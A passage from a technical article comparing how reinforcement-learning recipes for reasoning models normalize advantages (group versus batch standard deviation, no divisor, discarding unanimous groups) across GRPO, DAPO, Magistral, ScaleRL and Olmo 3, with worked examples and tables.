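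The paper connects this result to the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues described, but the group and batch standard deviations behave differently. With 0/1 rewards, σ is never below 0.331 in a mixed group of eight, while the batch standard deviation can fall much lower. The table gives the advantage of a single wrong answer in a group of eight, after subtracting the group mean:

| Correct answers in the batch | Batch standard deviation | Advantage, batch divisor | Advantage, group divisor |
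|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.75 | −2.65 |
| 80% | 0.40 | −2.19 | −2.65 |
| 87.5% | 0.33 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 95% | 0.22 | −4.01 | −2.65 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −8.79 | −2.65 |

When accuracy across the batch is above 87.5%, dividing by the batch standard deviation gives every group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers a larger update than GRPO would. The result on easy problems is therefore evidence against using the batch standard deviation when the model solves nearly everything, but it doesn't show that GRPO's division by the group standard deviation makes training unstable.

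In a second experiment, the researchers subtracted the group mean and compared dividing by the group standard deviation with dividing by the batch standard deviation. The batch divisor did better with both base models, which they attribute to smaller updates. That explanation works when the overall success rate is moderate, but the batch divisor makes updates larger once the model solves nearly all the easy problems. The experiment also had no run without a divisor, so it cannot show whether the batch divisor helped or the group divisor did harm.

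*Part I* also reports that batch-level normalization worked better with a larger reward scale, which is hard to explain by the formula. If there are only two possible rewards, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages at any scale, apart from the effect of ε. The difference probably came from another part of the training system or from chance.

*TRiMS* (2026), a method for training models to reason more briefly, switches to the batch standard deviation for the opposite reason. Its strict length limit cuts many answers short, so correct answers become rare. The paper argues that σ is then small, which makes the advantages too large. With groups of eight, the switch shrinks the advantages in a group with one correct answer only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the answers in the batch are correct. If one group in ten has a single correct answer and the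 rest have none, the batch standard deviation is 0.11, and the correct answer gets an advantage of +7.9 instead of +2.65.

The trainer can prevent this by discarding unanimous groups and then calculating the batch standard deviation from the remaining mean-centred advantages. The result is the root mean square of the mixed groups' σ values, so it cannot fall below 0.331 in groups of eight with 0/1 rewards. In the example, the correct answer would get +2.65 again.

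### Magistral

Mistral trained its first reasoning model by subtracting the group mean from each reward, filtering out groups with no difference in reward, and then dividing by the standard deviation of the advantages in each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update (*Magistral*, 2025). Its researchers also tried dividing by the group's σ and not dividing at all. They found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how quickly answers grew longer. They don't mention repeat runs or separate learning rates for this comparison.

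The choice of training problems may explain the tie. The researchers had a model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and removed problems that it never solved or solved too often. They then repeated the process on the full set with a stronger model. This filtering reduced the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000. If the comparison used similar data, it included few very easy or very hard problems for the divisor to reweight. GRPO's large-group difficulty weight varies only from 2 to 2.5 between success rates of 20% and 80%.

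Magistral's reward has several parts, which is a reason to avoid the group divisor. An answer earns 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 if it is right, with smaller adjustments for language and length. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is also badly formatted. Dividing by the group's σ gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer to a problem the others solved. Dividing instead by the minibatch standard deviation, if that is 0.4, gives only −0.22. The lack of a measurable difference suggests that such groups were too rare to matter much, perhaps because the model learned the format quickly.

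### Runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most used an 8-billion-parameter model and the Polaris mathematics problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 answers to each. They measured the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted a curve to it:

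$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" compares dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and not dividing at all. The three gave similar results in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The researchers chose the batch standard deviation for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it performed marginally better and they considered it theoretically sound.

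Later, longer runs reversed one choice in ScaleRL at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. One version restored division by the group's σ, another restored GRPO's rule for averaging token losses, and a third kept unanimous groups. None of these changes moved the ceiling by more than the 0.02 margin of error. None of the longer runs omitted the divisor entirely, so the evidence on removing it comes only from the shorter runs.

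Some other choices had larger effects:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the output layer (before ScaleRL) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 answers per batch instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
Varying the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the number of answers per batch fixed left the fitted curves almost unchanged, according to the researchers.

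The effect of a choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Higher precision raised the performance ceiling by 0.09 in the earlier recipe, but removing it from ScaleRL made little difference. The tie between the batch and group divisors is more convincing because it appeared in both short and long runs.

All the runs used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the reward scale made this less of a problem than in Hou's test. Khatri and colleagues gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so σ is 1 in an evenly split group and dividing by it changes nothing. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the division roughly doubles the advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division would have multiplied the advantages by 2 in the evenly split group and by 4.1 in the group with one correct answer.

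The paper concludes that normalization and loss averaging mainly affect how efficiently a model learns. The evidence for this is weaker than for the ceilings being similar. Each changed version had only one run, and the researchers acknowledge that the margin of error for B is hard to estimate.

### Discarding groups without replacing them

ScaleRL discards unanimous groups without sampling replacements. Its objective has no KL term, so discarding them changes only the divisor when the trainer averages the gradient. If 24 of 48 groups are mixed, averaging over 24 instead of 48 doubles the gradient.

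Even so, discarding unanimous groups raised the fitted ceiling in the shorter runs. This may be because discarding them stops the average gradient from shrinking as more groups become unanimous. The increase could also be due to chance, especially since keeping these groups made no clear difference to the ceiling in the longer run.

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with DAPO, but they left out DAPO's dynamic sampling because, in their system, a generator that drew many unanimous groups would have held up the others while it found replacements. Instead, they gave DAPO batches of 1,280 answers and discarded the unanimous groups, which still left more than the 768 answers in ScaleRL's batches. Their comparison therefore doesn't test whether replacing groups is worth the extra sampling.

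Removing easy problems had a clearer benefit. The trainer permanently dropped a problem once the model's past pass rate on it reached 90%, which raised the performance ceiling in the shorter runs. GRPO's division by σ gives such problems extra weight, so the result suggests that this weight is of little use, although dropping easy problems also leaves more compute for the others.

Discarding unanimous groups does more than rescale the gradient if the loss includes other terms. *IsoCompute Playbook* tested losses with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its word choices. On hard problems, where all-wrong groups are common, training became unstable and entropy grew out of control. Excluding unanimous groups from both terms reduced the problem, but training was most stable without either term.

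A more detailed reward can also make unanimous groups less common. Mistral's researchers tried rewarding code for the share of tests it passed instead of only for passing them all. In a 250-step experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, the trainer discarded a third as much data, but the model scored 2% lower on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The researchers suggest that partial rewards may have encouraged incorrect solutions.

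### What published recipes use

The table lists the choices in several published recipes, including the original GRPO:

| Recipe | Date | Divisor | Token losses averaged over | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | Group σ | Each answer, then the group | Kept |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Group σ | The group's tokens | Replaced |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | None | A fixed constant | Kept |
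| Magistral | June 2025 | Minibatch standard deviation | The group's tokens | Filtered out |
| Lite PPO | August 2025 | Batch standard deviation | The group's tokens | Kept |
| ScaleRL | October 2025 | Batch standard deviation | The group's tokens | Discarded, not replaced |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | None | The batch's tokens | Replaced |

None of the recipes from June 2025 onwards divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or by the length of each answer, but their developers didn't necessarily have strong evidence against either division. Mistral's researchers and Khatri and colleagues both chose a batch-level divisor after finding little difference between the options.

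*Part I* proposes Lite PPO, a recipe based on the paper's own results. Lite PPO did better than GRPO and DAPO on base models, but it differs from each of them in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

The Allen Institute for AI's recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a version of dynamic sampling, doesn't divide advantages by σ, and averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. Apart from clipping, each update therefore gives prompts and tokens the same relative weights as the plain policy gradient.

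Olmo 3's training data gives a good reason to avoid dividing by σ. It includes about 100,000 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and language models judge some of the answers. If a judge gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, the filter keeps the group, and dividing by σ would magnify that noise.

### Why some studies find larger effects

The four comparisons mainly use mathematics problems with known answers, and they mainly measure accuracy. Dividing by σ did much more harm in Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments, where the outcomes were random, but even there it barely changed accuracy.

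Single-attempt accuracy can also hide differences in which problems a model learns to solve. Khatri and colleagues measure the average pass rate on held-out problems, where a gain on an easy problem counts as much as an equal gain on a hard one. Two methods can have the same average even if one solves more problems at least once. On GSM8K, for example, MaxRL's lead over GRPO was much larger with 1,024 attempts than with one.

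Some tests also leave little room for improvement. The aligned Qwen3 models in *Part I*, which had already received training after the base stage, gained only about 2% in accuracy from reinforcement learning. Even if one divisor were much better than another, the difference in these models' final scores would probably be too small to detect in a single run.
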